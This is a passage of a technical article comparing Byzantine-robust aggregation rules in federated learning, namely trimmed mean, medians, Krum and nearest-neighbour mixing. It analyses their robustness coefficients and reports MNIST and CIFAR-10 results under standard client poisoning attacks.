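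A trimmed mean can therefore have the best possible κ and still be far from optimal for high-dimensional vectors. The lower bound on κ comes from one-dimensional examples, where the total variance equals the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

With few clients, however, the factor d overstates the problem. The number of honest clients limits how far the total variance can exceed the largest eigenvalue, as in the conversion between κ and ξ, even if the model has a million parameters. The server cannot determine from thirteen vectors which other directions honest clients would have used.

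Rules that examine the covariance also take more computation. Allouah and colleagues point out that the computation needed for nearest-neighbour mixing grows only linearly with d, unlike that for spectral methods. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still includes the median and the trimmed mean among its options because they are simple, fast and accurate in low dimension, though it says their dependence on d is not optimal.

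### Seventeen clients learning to read digits

The paper on mixing also tests the rules in training. In its main experiment, seventeen clients, four of them Byzantine, trained a small convolutional network for 800 steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each honest client computed gradients on 25 images at a time and sent its momentum. The data were divided so unevenly that some clients were likely to hold images of only one digit. Allouah and colleagues ran every combination of rule and attack with five random seeds.

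The Byzantine clients used five attacks:

- A Little Is Enough: they send the honest mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation in each coordinate.
- Fall of Empires: they send the honest mean multiplied by 1 − η, for some number η.
- Sign flipping: they send the honest mean with its sign reversed.
- Label flipping: they train on wrong labels, with each digit l relabelled as 9 − l.
- Mimic: they all copy one honest client.

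For the first two attacks, the attackers searched at every step for the multiplier that moved the server's output furthest from the honest mean. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.03 per cent, and guessing would give about 10 per cent.

| Rule | κ* at n = 17, f = 4 | Lowest accuracy, rule alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
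|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2.49 to 8.42 | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.60 | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |
| Geometric median | 1.60 | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |

Krum has the largest coefficient and the lowest accuracy, but the coefficients do not predict the rest of the ranking. The two medians are 38 percentage points apart although their coefficients are equal, and the order-optimal trimmed mean is 30 points behind the geometric median. This 30-point gap is about five times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain it. After mixing, the trimmed mean leads the geometric median by less than one standard error.

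Measured accuracy disagrees with the coefficients most clearly for mixing, which raises the trimmed mean's κ* from 0.44 to at least 1.78 but also raises its lowest accuracy from 27 to 79 per cent. The equally spaced vectors of high dimension give a rough version of the average-case analysis that Allouah and colleagues suggested. If the attackers are far away, the thirteen nearest vectors to each honest one are the thirteen honest vectors, so mixing turns every honest vector into the honest mean and the error vanishes. To cause an error, the attackers have to come closer to the honest vectors than those are to one another. If they do so in a single new direction, the ratio is between 0.11 and 0.13 for all four rules when they are applied after mixing. Without mixing, the ratio is 0.26 for the trimmed mean and up to 2.49 for Krum, so both gain from mixing.

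The geometric median on its own has a ratio of up to 0.14, so by this estimate mixing should help it little. It gained the least in the experiment, and under the A Little Is Enough attack, mixing lowered its accuracy from 92.01 to 81.26 per cent. But mixing raised its accuracy from 57.86 to 86.33 per cent under sign flipping, which had been its worst attack, and the estimate does not explain this gain. A better attack on mixing might also raise the ratio above 0.13.

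### How a small error can stop learning

The coefficient κ measures the error relative to the honest variance, but training depends on the error relative to the honest gradient. When clients have very different data, the variance can be much larger than the squared length of the gradient, and even a rule with a small κ can return a vector unrelated to the gradient.

Suppose all seventeen clients are honest and each sends a vector with a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 everywhere else. A trimmed mean set for four attackers drops the four largest values in each coordinate, including the only 1, so it outputs 0 everywhere and the model does not move. The squared error is still only 1/16 of the honest variance, well within the rule's guarantee. The coordinate-wise median also outputs 0, but the geometric median outputs the honest mean exactly.

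Under label flipping on MNIST, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean reached 33.34 and 36.87 per cent accuracy, while the geometric median reached 93.94 per cent. A similar effect may explain this gap, since few clients may hold a given digit and the coordinate-wise rules can discard what those clients send. The results do not prove this, because the rules also differ in other ways.

The theorems about κ bound the error in one round and the average squared gradient over many rounds. They don't guarantee any particular accuracy, so the experiment cannot refute them. When the data are very uneven, G² is large, and the bound κG² can be too weak to guarantee any learning, even for the trimmed mean.

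The experiment also does not find each rule's worst case. Even the attacks with a tuned multiplier search along only one line, so a rule that did well may not have faced the attacks that would hurt it most. Each accuracy is the highest reached at any of the 800 steps. A server without test images could not choose that step, and a model that learned and later collapsed would still score well. Allouah and colleagues also cap the length of the gradients, which they say may itself make aggregation more robust.

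The paper runs a more direct test by measuring the ratio during training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with two attackers among seventeen clients. At each step it divides the distance between the server's output and the honest mean by the honest standard deviation. The ratio is more stable with mixing than with bucketing, and consistently lower. The paper calls the ratio an estimate of κ, but it estimates √κ because it is a ratio of distances.

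### Krum, Multi-Krum and a later benchmark

*SpectralKrum*, from December 2025, compares the same rules with Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. The data are as uneven as in the main MNIST experiment, and ten of 100 clients take part in each round. The network has about 10,000 parameters. Runs under attack have two malicious clients. The accuracies below are averages over all training rounds, so they also reflect how fast the model learned.

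| Rule | No attack | Lowest across six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 47.5% |

Krum's accuracy is about half of Multi-Krum's even without an attack, so the attackers cannot be the main reason for the gap. The calculation for high dimension suggests that Krum does worse because it selects a single vector, while Multi-Krum averages several. A single vector has a ratio of 1, and an average of six out of ten honest vectors has a ratio of 0.07. Uneven data can widen the gap, as in the earlier example with imbalanced classes.

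The benchmark only partly confirms the MNIST ranking. The geometric median again beats the trimmed mean without attackers, and also under five of the six attacks. Under the sixth, "adaptive steer", which is designed to resemble past updates, the geometric median's accuracy falls to 39.6 per cent and the trimmed mean's to 45.2 per cent. The trimmed mean is therefore ahead when the rules are ranked by their lowest accuracy, whereas the geometric median was ahead on MNIST. One additional attack is enough to change this order, and the paper doesn't report how much these averages vary between seeds.

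Multi-Krum's advantage over Krum is better supported. Bareilles and colleagues list four papers that compare the two directly, including *SpectralKrum* and the original 2017 paper on Krum, and report that in all four Multi-Krum was more robust and training was faster. In their own 2026 experiments, they plot the bounds on κ* and do not train a model.
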